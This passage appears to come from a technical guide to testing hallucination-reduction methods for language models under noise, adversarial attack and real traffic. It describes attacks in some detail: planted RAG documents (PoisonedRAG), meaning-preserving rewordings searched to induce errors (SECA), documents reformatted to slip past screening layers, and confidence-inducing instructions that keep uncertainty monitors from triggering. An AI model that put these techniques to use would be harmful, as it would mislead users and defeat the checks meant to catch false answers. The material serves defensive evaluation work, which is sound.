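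A small drop in score can also be a large relative loss. *RealWebAssist* (2025) recorded real users' instructions to a system that operates websites. The system completed 10.3 percent of tasks from perfect transcripts. Speech recognition lowered this by 1.9 points, and background noise lowered it by another 1.9. The paper takes the small size of these drops as a sign that context helps the model work out what the speaker meant, but together they removed more than a third of the system's successes.

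*QE-RAG* (2025) found that correcting the query before the search reduced the harm from simulated typing errors. But correction can introduce mistakes, because spelling checkers often flag specialist terms that aren't in their dictionaries. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025) gives the example of "agentic". A company can reduce this risk by adding its product names and technical terms to the checker's dictionary. As with other rewrites, the system can also search with both the original and the corrected query.

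### A test plan

A developer can test any input-level method under noise as follows.

1. Take at least several hundred questions with known answers and make versions in which about 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent of the words contain an error. Use neighboring keys, swapped letters and missing spaces. Test missing words separately, and record which questions have become unanswerable.
2. Add real samples. Ask people to retype some of the questions without looking at the screen, and others to read them aloud in an ordinary room. Include speakers with the accents, dialects and language mixtures that the system will meet.
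3. Collect some questions that users wrote themselves, and have someone correct the obvious mistakes. The score on the corrected version shows the most that a perfect cleaner could achieve.
4. Run every version with and without the method. Include an ordinary spelling checker as a cheap alternative.
5. Run the clean questions twice without any change. Hu and colleagues found that 7.5 percent of verdicts changed between two such runs, so a similar number of changes under noise means little.
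6. Give the judge the clean question and the reference answer, not the damaged question. Count requests for clarification separately from refusals and wrong answers, because they are the right response to an unanswerable question.
7. Record how often the method edits a question and which part of it did so. With POaaS, such a record would quickly show whether the software follows the printed thresholds.

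For each noise level and each real sample, an evaluation should report both how much the method lowers the hallucination rate and the rate that remains. Suppose a method lowers the rate from 20 to 18 percent on clean questions and from 45 to 35 percent on noisy ones. The gain is five times as large on noisy questions, but they still produce hallucinations nearly twice as often as clean ones. If 35 percent is too high for the intended use, the method isn't ready, despite the larger gain.

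## Testing against deliberately misleading input

A model's average performance on questions with random noise gives little information about the worst case, because an attacker can search for a wording that fails. In the QueryBandits tests, for example, GPT-4o failed on one to three of five rewordings of each question. Picking one rewording at random would produce a wrong answer 20 to 60 percent of the time, but trying all five would produce at least one every time.

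The hallucination rate under attack is the share of questions for which the attacker finds at least one input that makes the model hallucinate. To measure a method's gain under attack, a tester has to run the search for such inputs twice, once against the baseline and once against the model with the method. Reusing the inputs that made the baseline hallucinate tests the method only against attacks designed for a system without it, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the method and designs inputs against it.

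### What the attacker can change

A threat model describes what an attacker can change, see and try. The table groups made-up examples into four cases by what the attacker controls.

| Attacker controls | Example | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| A detail in the question | An invented test result in a patient's record | Anyone who can write in a text that the user pastes in |
| The wording of the question | An accurate but convoluted question about a tax deadline | The person asking |
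| Some of the documents | A wrong dose on a public wiki that the system searches | Anyone who can add to the collection |
| The image | A photo of a label with changes too faint to notice | Anyone who supplies the photo |

Developers should first work out which of these applies to their system. A company whose system searches only its own manuals faces little risk from planted documents unless insiders plant them. People rarely want wrong answers to their own questions, although some may want to embarrass a company or hold it to a false promise. Tests with hostile wording are still useful, because an honest user may happen to use wording that makes the system fail.

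### False details in the question

In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 300 simulated patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They tested each model separately under standard settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and at temperature 0. They counted an answer as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail. In *New Model, Old Risks*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on GPT-5.

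| Model | Hallucination rate, standard | With warning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

The warning helped in every row, while temperature 0 made no significant difference. GPT-5 accepted invented details more often than GPT-4o by default, but the warning reduced GPT-5's rate far more, so a developer can't infer how well a warning works from how the model behaves without one. Results varied widely between models. Medical Economics (2025) reported rates of up to 83 percent without safeguards.

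An attacker could produce worse rates than these, because the invented details were fixed in advance and someone who knew about the warning could look for details that get past it. Every case contained a false detail, so the study also couldn't measure the warning's side effects. A warned model may start to doubt genuine findings, just as false-premise checks cast doubt on true premises.

Suppose 1 record in 100 contains a false detail, and the warning prevents 22 hallucinations per 100 such records, the average improvement in the first study. In 10,000 records, it would prevent 22 hallucinations. If it made the model wrongly reject a genuine detail in 1 percent of the other 9,900 records, it would cause 99 new errors. A hospital would need to know how many hallucinations the warning prevents and how many errors it causes before adding it to every request.

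### Rewording that keeps the meaning

An attacker can also rephrase a question without changing any of its facts. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" and "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Both have the same answer, but a model may get only one right.

SECA automates the search for such rewordings. One model generates them, another filters out those that change the meaning, and the search keeps the ones that make a particular wrong answer more likely. Liang and colleagues used 347 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, all ones where every target model favored the correct option. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 30 trials produced a wrong option with a false or unfaithful explanation.

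| Model | Original wording | SECA wording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |

These figures count a question as failed if the model fails it even once in 30 trials, so they are higher than ordinary hallucination rates. If every question had the same chance of failing, Qwen's figures would correspond to about 0.4 percent per trial with the original wording and 1.5 percent with SECA's. Failures this rare would be hard to notice in a test that asks each question once.

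Some of the successes may come from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. Two people reviewed a sample of the meaning checks. Of the rewordings that the checking model had accepted, one reviewer agreed with only 77 percent and the other with only 68 percent. Liang and colleagues report no meaning errors in SECA's final questions, but they used the same kind of model to check them.

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) used SECA and other search methods to reword questions about supplied documents without changing the questions' meaning (*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*). They tested ten models on three datasets and kept the documents fixed, so any change in the answer came from the question's wording. On the FaithEval dataset, a version of SECA that used only the models' answers turned 70 percent of GPT-5-mini's faithful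 answers into unfaithful ones, so an attacker doesn't need access to a model's internal signals.

The 70 percent figure overstates the danger to users because FaithEval's documents are deliberately false, and a model that ignores them and gives the true answer counts as hallucinating. On ANAH-v2, a broader dataset, the same search succeeded against the five commercial models in 10 to 40 percent of cases. In about 23 percent of successful attacks on these models, the model abstained by refusing, hedging or claiming to lack information. The tests were also small. Sharma and colleagues report using 100 examples per dataset, but nearly all the commercial models' scores are multiples of 2 percent, which suggests 50 for those models.

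SECA's rewordings tended to be longer and more varied in vocabulary than the originals, so a rewriter that makes every question short and plain might undo some attacks. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of rewriting among the protections they leave to future work. A fair test would let the attacker search again with the rewriter in place, since some wordings may mislead the rewriter or still work after rewriting.

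### Planted documents

A RAG system gives the model text written by other people, some of whom may be attackers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker writes texts that resemble a chosen question and state a false answer, then adds them to the collection the system searches. With five such texts per question in a collection of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90 percent of the time.

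Several simple protections did poorly against this attack. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, summarize the original results:

- Rewording the question before the search left a success rate of 79 to 93 percent, because the planted texts match the question's meaning as well as its words.
- Retrieving more passages, up to 50, still left 41 percent.
- Removing duplicate texts changed nothing, because the planted texts all differed slightly.
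- Filtering out unnatural text did worse than guessing, because a language model had written the planted texts and they read smoothly.

The attack's success depends partly on the quality of the search. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that attacks like PoisonedRAG work only when planted texts outnumber texts with the correct answer among the retrieved passages. If so, a search that often misses the right passage also makes an attack easier, because a single planted text is enough when no retrieved passage contains the correct answer. The same paper presents an attack that needs only one planted text, and Mohanty and colleagues cite success rates of 86 to 98 percent for it.

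Later protections do better, but their ranking depends on how the tester scores an attack. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compared three protections on Llama-3-8B, which received five passages per question, one of them planted. TrustRAG filters the passages and resolves conflicts between them. KeywordAgg gets a separate answer from each passage and combines the keywords from those answers. The simplest protection instructs the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. The table shows results for 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. A judge model classified whether each answer endorsed the attacker's false answer or only mentioned it.

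| Protection | Answers that mention the false answer | Answers that endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 42 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |
| KeywordAgg | 42 | 20 |
| Caution prompt | 70 | 55 |

KeywordAgg looks best if judged by how many answers mention the false claim, but TrustRAG is well ahead if judged by how many endorse it. Endorsements are closer to what matters to users, because a model can mention a false claim in order to reject it. On HotpotQA, an automatic count suggested that TrustRAG prevented 20 false answers and introduced 20 new ones. Dahal and Xiong read these 40 pairs of answers and confirmed 16 of the prevented false answers but only 6 of the new ones, a net reduction of 10.

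The caution prompt worsened results on both sets of questions, with endorsements rising from 35 to 61 percent on HotpotQA. The opposite result in the clinical study may be due to differences in the models, the wording of the warning, or the location of the false information. A warning that helps with false details in a question may do harm when the false information comes from documents.

Some protections work only while planted texts are rare. Dahal and Xiong also tested a detector that makes the system abstain when search scores look unusual. With one planted passage among the five, it caught 59 of 60 answers containing the false claim. When all five were planted, it caught none, probably because no genuine passage remained for comparison. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) cites a broader benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 protections, in which combined protections did better than single ones but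 still left some risk.

### Altered images and the lesson from classifiers

Small changes to pixels can make a model mislabel an image that looks normal to a person. In the usual attack on an image classifier, as Liang and colleagues describe it, the attacker chooses a wrong label and looks for the change most likely to produce it, within a limit on how much the image may differ from the original.

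Around 2017, researchers proposed protecting image classifiers by filtering images before classification, using methods such as cropping, compression and smoothing. These filters seemed to work against the attacks of the time, which used the classifier's gradients (measures of how a small change to each pixel affects the output). Filters that round values or make random changes disrupt the gradient calculation, so these attacks can fail to find a harmful change even when one exists.

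*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses against deliberately misleading input, all from a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on disrupting gradients. When the researchers designed attacks to account for each defense, six of the seven failed completely and the other failed in part. One of the six used input transformations such as cropping and compression, and the new attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent.

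The image filters in Arif and colleagues' study have the same weakness in principle, because an attacker who knows the filter can choose changes that survive it. The study's sharpening formula might amplify those changes, since it exaggerates fine detail. However, Athalye and colleagues had full access to the inner workings of the classifiers they attacked, so their experiments don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a current vision-language model that an attacker can reach only over the internet.

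### Adaptive attacks on text

Mohanty and colleagues built a defense with three layers. The first screens documents when they enter the collection, the second ranks retrieved documents by how trustworthy they seem, and the third compares answers from three different models. Against the original texts from the PoisonedRAG attack, the defense reduced the attack's success rate on the Natural Questions benchmark from 79 to 1 percent.

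When the planted documents were reformatted with their false claims unchanged, all 500 tested documents got past the screening layer, and the other two layers couldn't make up for that failure.

| Planted documents | Success without protection | Success with protection |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 1% |
| Adapted to the screening layer | 56% | 62% |

An attacker facing an unprotected system would use the original documents and succeed 79 percent of the time. Against the protected system, the attacker would use the adapted documents and succeed 62 percent of the time. If the two tests are otherwise comparable, the protection lowers the attacker's success rate by up to 17 points. That is smaller than the 78-point reduction in the first row, but comparing 62 with 56 percent understates the effect by making the protection look useless. An attacker who also adapted to the other two layers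 might reduce the gain further.

The layers failed together because all three models read the same passages, and a passage that misled one tended to mislead the others. In one test, the attack succeeded nearly 99 percent of the time while agreement between the models reached 0.96 out of a maximum of 1, so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of truth would have trusted these answers most.

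*Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protections, says that attackers who adapt to a defense routinely defeat it, even when it had seemed to work. Of the 47 studies it classes as dealing with planted documents, hostile instructions and false sourcing, 45 percent report adaptive attacks as one way protection fails.

Rashid, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that their method is different in kind. In *Trust Me, I Can Handle It*, they prompt the model to imagine how a question might be part of an attack, plan a defense, and only then answer. They report 92 to 99 percent accuracy on adversarial questions. They also argue that an attacker who knows the method can't remove these reasoning steps, but the attacker only needs to find an input that still leads to a wrong answer after the steps have run, as with the image filters.

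The classifier results justify requiring adaptive tests for language models, but they don't prove that every input-level method will fail. Text attacks face an obstacle that image attacks don't, because changing even one word can change the question. Methods that supply correct, trusted information may also hold up better than those designed only to recognize attacks, though this needs testing.

### Attacks on the signal that triggers protection

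Many systems intervene only when an estimate of the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. They may then search for documents, ask a clarifying question or decline to answer. An attacker can bypass these protections with input that leads the model to a wrong answer while keeping the uncertainty estimate below the threshold.

In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested 19 ways of estimating uncertainty on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. They altered 1,000 general-knowledge questions and 1,000 math problems in three ways: putting earlier chat messages in front, introducing one or two wrong characters, and adding an instruction designed to make the model overconfident. They scored each method by how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

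Most estimates withstood the chat history and typing errors, but the added instruction to be confident and direct made many perform worse. On GPT-4o-mini, it most affected estimates based on the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. Estimates that compare several answers to the same question were affected less, probably because an instruction to sound confident doesn't make invented answers agree with each other. An attacker who can steer all the answers toward the same mistake would defeat these estimates too.

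Deployers can cause this problem themselves. A company might tell its assistant to give clear answers without hesitation because customers prefer them. If the system uses uncertainty estimates, the developer should test those estimates with the company's full instructions in place.

The threshold is another weak point, even without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a target share of hallucinations, then measured how far the actual share was from the target. For one method, which asks Llama whether its answer is true, the average error on general-knowledge questions was 3.5 percentage points when they set the threshold on similar questions and 25.5 points when they set it on math problems. A system meant to catch 80 percent of hallucinations could therefore catch far fewer if its users ask different kinds of questions from those used to set the threshold.

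Suppose a system searches documents only when its uncertainty estimate flags an answer. In this invented example, the estimate flags 90 percent of wrong answers and the search corrects 80 percent of those, so the system corrects 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of all wrong answers. If an attack lowers the flagged share to 40 percent, the system corrects only 32 percent, even though the search works as well as before.

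### What ten attempts can do

Attackers can usually try again, so a filter that stops 90 percent of attacks offers limited protection. If an attacker makes ten attempts and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves about a 65 percent chance that at least one gets through. To keep that chance below 5 percent, the filter would have to stop about 99.5 percent of attacks.

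Independence between attempts is a strong assumption. The table shows how the result changes if the first attempt still has a 10 percent chance of success on average, but the success of later attempts depends on earlier ones or on the question.

| Relation between attempts | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| All ten are copies, so the filter stops all or none | 10% |
| A fifth of questions are weak (50% per attempt), the rest are safe | 20% |
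| Independent | 65% |
| The attacker learns, adding 5 points after each failure | 98% |

The last row is the most worrying because SECA and similar searches learn from earlier attempts. The second row is a reason to record results by question. If most successful attacks come from a few weak questions, the developer can concentrate on those, but blocking a few known failures will do little if the successes are spread evenly.

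If three independent layers of protection each let 10 percent of attacks through, only 0.1 percent would pass all three. But Mohanty and colleagues' layers used the same evidence, so multiplying their failure rates would have greatly overstated the protection.

### What a fair test must state

A claim that a method withstands attack means little unless the tester says what the attacker knew. The attacker might know nothing about the method, know that it exists, or have its code and thresholds. In Mohanty and colleagues' tests, the result rose from 1 to 62 percent when the attacker adapted to one layer. Developers who publish their method, or use a published one, should assume that attackers know it.

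The tester should also describe the attacker's access to the system. An attacker who sees only the answers has less to work with than one who sees word probabilities or can run a copy of the model, and one who can edit the document collection poses a different threat from one who can only ask questions. The description should also include the exact model version, because a result for one version may not hold after an update. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of GPT-3.5. The middle version was better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules but was the worst of the three at choosing a correct answer over a false one.

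The tester should state the number of attempts and whether one success is enough for the attack to count as successful. Limiting how often a user can query the system slows an attack, but it doesn't prevent practice on copies or similar models. Liu and colleagues created some of their hostile inputs with other models before trying them on the target. The tester should therefore report any such practice separately from attempts on the system itself.

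Finally, the tester has to measure any harm the protection does to ordinary users. Dahal and Xiong do this by collecting four answers to each question, with and without the planted passage and with and without the protection. The answers without the planted passage show harm that an attack success rate doesn't measure. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG increased by 9 percentage points the share of these answers that mentioned the attacker's false claim, even though nobody had planted it. The tester should also report refusals, delays and accuracy on normal questions.

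Even a detector that rarely raises false alarms can do more harm than good when attacks are rare. Dahal and Xiong set their detector to raise false alarms on about 1 percent of clean questions. Suppose that planted passages would produce false answers to 100 of every 100,000 questions. At the detection rate they found with one planted passage, the detector would catch about 98 of these, but it would also make the system abstain on about 999 harmless questions, roughly ten for each false answer it prevented.

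## Testing on real traffic before and after release

The tests described so far use questions that someone chose, altered or wrote. Users' own messages differ from these in ways nobody can fully predict. Developers should therefore also test a method on real traffic from the system it is meant for, first without showing users the resulting answers and then by releasing it to a small share of users.

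### What real traffic adds

People who build benchmarks usually remove questions that have no agreed answer, but users still ask them. For example, a bank customer may ask whether her loan application will succeed. No document contains the answer, and a good reply would explain what the decision depends on. Supplying documents can do harm here, because models abstain less often when given documents, even unhelpful ones.

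Users also spread a question over several messages. Someone who has asked how to open an account may then write, "and for my son?" That message alone contains almost no useful search terms. If the search uses the whole conversation, the query may include a mistake from an earlier answer.

Facts and documents change while a system is running, so a test on a single day would miss many errors and inconsistencies. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and graded answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented an outdated figure or policy as current, and some gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. The ODI, which has published a benchmark of citizens' questions about public services, also reports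 high levels of inconsistency.

Methods also take time and cost money. The question editor POaaS takes about a second per question, and some systems skip an extra step when it is slow. Suppose a method gains 5 points but runs out of time on a fifth of requests, which then go to the model unchanged. The gain over all traffic is 4 points, or less if the requests that time out are the long, unclear ones that would have benefited most.

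### Reweighting a benchmark gain

The first section showed how a different mix of questions can turn a gain into a loss. The same arithmetic gives a rough forecast for real traffic. If w is the share of traffic that belongs to a question type and G is the gain on that type, then

gain on traffic = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Question type | Gain | Share of benchmark | Share of traffic |
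|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | 8 points | 90% | 50% |
| Incomplete | 1 point | 10% | 30% |
| Unanswerable | −5 points | 0% | 20% |

The benchmark gain is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3 points. On traffic it is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.3 points, less than half as much. The benchmark contains no unanswerable questions, so the developer has to collect some from the traffic to detect the 5-point loss on them.

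People can estimate the shares by sorting a random sample of messages by type. With 300 messages, a share of 20 percent could be off by about 4.5 points, which matters little here. If the true share of unanswerable questions were 25 percent and the other two types kept their proportions, the gain would be 2.8 points instead of 3.3.

The gains by type are harder to estimate precisely. Suppose the developer tests 200 questions of each type and a fifth of the verdicts change. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain on traffic then runs from about −0.5 to 7.1 points, so even 600 questions are too few to show whether the method helps.

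The forecast also assumes that a method helps equally with all well-formed questions. A question about a film director and one about mortgage rules may both be well-formed, but a method that searches Wikipedia will probably help only with the first. A developer can divide questions into finer types, but each type will then have fewer test questions.

### An audit of legal research tools

Outsiders usually can't see a company's traffic, but they can test its product as customers receive it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three legal research tools that use retrieval, made by LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive had said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

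Magesh and colleagues prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't drop any after seeing the results. The set had 80 general legal questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or period, 30 about simple facts and 22 with a false premise. The researchers graded every response by hand, counting it as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or gave no sources for its key claims. Another grader scored 48 of the responses independently and agreed with the original grade on 85 percent of them.

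The table shows percentages of all responses, except in the last column, which leaves out incomplete ones and is calculated from the others.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but only because Ask Practical Law AI rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or wrongly sourced almost half the time.

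The first version of the study did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) objected, fairly, that the executive's "nearly zero" claim referred to that product, not the one Magesh and colleagues had tested. Thomson Reuters then gave them access, and the product had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

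LexisNexis replied that its own data suggested a much lower rate, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). In its own *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company added that it promised reliable linked citations, not perfection. That promise covers very little, because an answer can be false even when its link works. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI gave a false answer with a working link to a real case by another judge.

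Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (June 2024) reported that Thomson Reuters objected to the study because it included types of question the company rarely or never sees. The company put the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90 percent "based on how our customers use it". In its own test, which used hundreds of real questions, two lawyers graded each answer and a third settled disagreements.

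Magesh and colleagues partly accept this argument about the traffic mix. They chose hard questions on purpose and don't present their rates as estimates for all legal queries. But for the mix alone to raise accuracy from 42 percent to 90, the tool would have to be at least 90 percent accurate on some type of question that customers often ask. Magesh and colleagues found high hallucination rates even on general legal questions, so reweighting their four question types probably can't close the gap, though customers may ask easier questions within each type.

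Thomson Reuters and the audit may also define accuracy differently, and the company's reply doesn't give its definition. If the company counted incomplete answers as accurate as long as nothing in them was false, the comparable figure from the audit would be 67 percent, not 42. Checking this would require the questions and grades from the company's own test.

The audit also can't show how much of the result is due to retrieval. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieved documents, but Magesh and colleagues had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its hallucination rate. The tools also differ from GPT-4 in their instructions and checks. Normally only the vendor can isolate the effect of retrieval, by running the same product with its search turned off.

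An audit can still suggest where a product fails. Magesh and colleagues compared the retrieved documents with the answers and found that poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20 percent of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the search had found relevant material. Better search would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw. These results are from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards.

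### Audits of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reports a larger audit of general assistants. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them.

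That figure includes missing context and poor sourcing, so it is not a hallucination rate. The closest category to hallucination is significant accuracy problems, which affected 20 percent of answers. Gemini raised the overall average a good deal, mainly because of its sourcing. Some kind of significant problem affected 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three.

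The results also depend on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. With only 30 questions, a different choice of news stories could have changed the average noticeably, however many answers the journalists graded. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use them as sources where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. They also have a commercial interest in how assistants treat their work.

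The share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC round to 37 percent in the international one. Refusals also fell, from 3 percent in the first round to 0.5 percent in the international one, so the assistants didn't improve by declining more questions. The products had changed in several ways between the rounds, and nobody outside the companies can say which change helped.

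Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that a later Polish replication gave similar results. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the original 45 percent figure, although the answers behind it were more than a year old.

A newer audit by other researchers found much higher accuracy, at least on clear questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 questions about same-day BBC reports. According to the preprint behind it, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the chatbots could search the web, and software generated the questions and scored the answers. Four leading models scored 88 to 96 percent on well-formed multiple-choice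 questions. In a further test, the researchers put one subtle falsehood into each question, and the same four models' accuracy ranged from 19 percent for GPT-5 to 70 percent for Grok 4.

In the small sample of chatbot conversations described in the section on rewriting, about 13 percent of questions had a false premise. At that share, GPT-5's accuracy would be 79 to 86 percent instead of 88 to 96 percent (0.87 × 88 + 0.13 × 19 = 79; 0.87 × 96 + 0.13 × 19 = 86). This estimate is rough because users' own mistakes may be easier to spot than planted ones. Accuracy was also 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

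The researchers found that 39 percent of the 1,497 wrong answers occurred because the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and another 33 percent because it answered from a related source with different facts. Average accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent for the other five regional services. Hindi accuracy was lower mainly because the search often returned English pages instead of the Hindi report. A developer whose users write in several languages should measure a method's gain separately in each language.

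### Reading a developer's own figures

Many developers release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. If the card gives a hallucination rate for prompts like those of the developer's users, that rate is closer to real use than a benchmark score. But the users of a general chatbot ask different questions from a bank's customers. The card also covers only the model, so a deployer can learn something about its baseline from it, but not how much an input-level method would help.

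To interpret a hallucination rate, the reader needs to know whether the model could search the web, whether people or a judge model graded the answers, and whether the rate refers to claims or to whole answers. The last distinction can change the rate a lot. If each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, an answer with 20 claims has a 33 percent chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of containing at least one false claim. Magesh and colleagues mention length as one reason for Westlaw's high rate. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

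### Running the method silently

Unlike outside auditors, a deployer can run the same product with and without the method. The safest way to begin is a silent trial, also called a shadow test. The system sends a copy of each live request through the new method, but users see only the current system's answer. The deployer stores both answers and the documents behind them, because a policy may change before a grader checks the answers against it.

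If the system can take actions, such as changing a booking, the silent copy must not be able to take them. The graders also need permission to read users' messages, which may be private.

The graders should check answers to a random sample of all requests. Complaints are a poor substitute, because users don't report hallucinations that convince them. The developer should add extra cases of rare but important requests, such as questions about medicine doses, then weight them back to their true share in the overall results. As in the earlier tests, graders should see the two systems' answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote which, and should count refusals and requests for clarification separately.

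One grader per answer is rarely enough. In a study by Chen and colleagues, trained annotators checked sentences against long documents. Individual annotators were right about 77 percent of the time, but when two agreed, they were right 89 percent of the time. Two graders, with a third for disagreements, are a reasonable minimum for answers that matter.

A silent trial uses this labor efficiently because both systems answer the same questions. Suppose the current system hallucinates on 6 percent of requests, the new method hallucinates on 4 percent, and the verdict differs between them on 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs 7.84 × (0.05 − 0.0004)/0.0004, or about 970 questions, by the formula in the section on checking a reported gain. With two answers per question, that is about 1,940 answers to label.

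A silent trial can test only one reply at a time, since the user's next message responds to the answer they saw, not the new one. It also can't show whether users would misread the new answers or give up waiting for them.

### Releasing to a small share of users

If the silent trial shows a gain and no serious loss on any important type of question, the developer can give the method to perhaps 5 percent of users. The developer should assign users at random and keep each one in the same group, so that no conversation switches between systems. The comparison group keeps the current system.

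The two groups now ask different questions, so the test needs more labels. To detect a fall from 6 to 4 percent with 80 percent power, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96)/0.02² ≈ 1,860

labeled answers, or about 3,720 in total. If each takes five minutes and two people grade it, that is 620 hours of work. A larger effect is much cheaper to detect. A fall from 6 to 3 percent needs only about 750 answers per group.

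The formula assumes independent answers. Answers to the same user tend to fail together, for example because the user writes unclearly, so the simplest solution is to label one random answer per user. The developer should also set the sample size in advance and not stop early because a result looks promising, though serious harm is a good reason to stop. Someone who checks the results every day and stops at the first significant difference will often stop at one that is due to chance.

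After full release, the developer can keep labeling a smaller sample of answers every week. With 200 labeled answers and a true rate of 6 percent, the measured rate could be off by about 3 points in either direction. One week's sample can reveal a sudden failure but not a slow decline, so the developer should also combine samples from several weeks.

Reporting results by question type prevents a change in traffic from being mistaken for a decline in the method. Suppose a model using the method hallucinates on 3 percent of well-formed questions and 12 percent of incomplete ones. If incomplete questions rise from 20 to 40 percent of traffic, perhaps because a new phone app encourages short messages, the overall rate rises from 4.8 to 6.6 percent. The method still works as well as before on each type, so the right response is probably to change the app or ask users for the missing details.

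### Why automatic monitoring needs its own test

Labeling by hand is slow, so many developers use a detector to flag suspect answers. But a detector that scores well on one dataset may not do well on another, and the same is true of the methods it monitors.

Some detectors use a model's internal signals. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading method owed much of its success on RAGTruth, a set of labeled answers based on supplied documents, to a misleading pattern in the data. All the detectors it analyzed performed close to random on data unlike their training data. A detector trained on last year's support questions could therefore give almost meaningless alarms when customers start asking about a new product.

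Detectors that read only the text also vary in accuracy. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested seven of them on 6,500 examples, about half of which contained hallucinations. The table shows the accuracy of four detectors on short factual answers from the SQuAD v2 dataset and on summaries of government reports.

| Detector | Short answers | Report summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Quotient Detections | 92.0% | 59.7% |
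| Azure Groundedness | 91.2% | 50.0% |
| Patronus Lynx 8B | 89.0% | 94.3% |
| Vectara HHEM-2.1-Open | 81.8% | 91.5% |

A company that chose Quotient Detections or Azure Groundedness for its score on short answers would get results little better than guessing on long summaries. Emery and colleagues work for Quotient AI, which makes the detector with the highest overall accuracy, but their results by dataset show its weakness on long summaries. They attribute this to the detector checking one sentence at a time, which loses the connections between sentences and leads it to flag faithful summaries.

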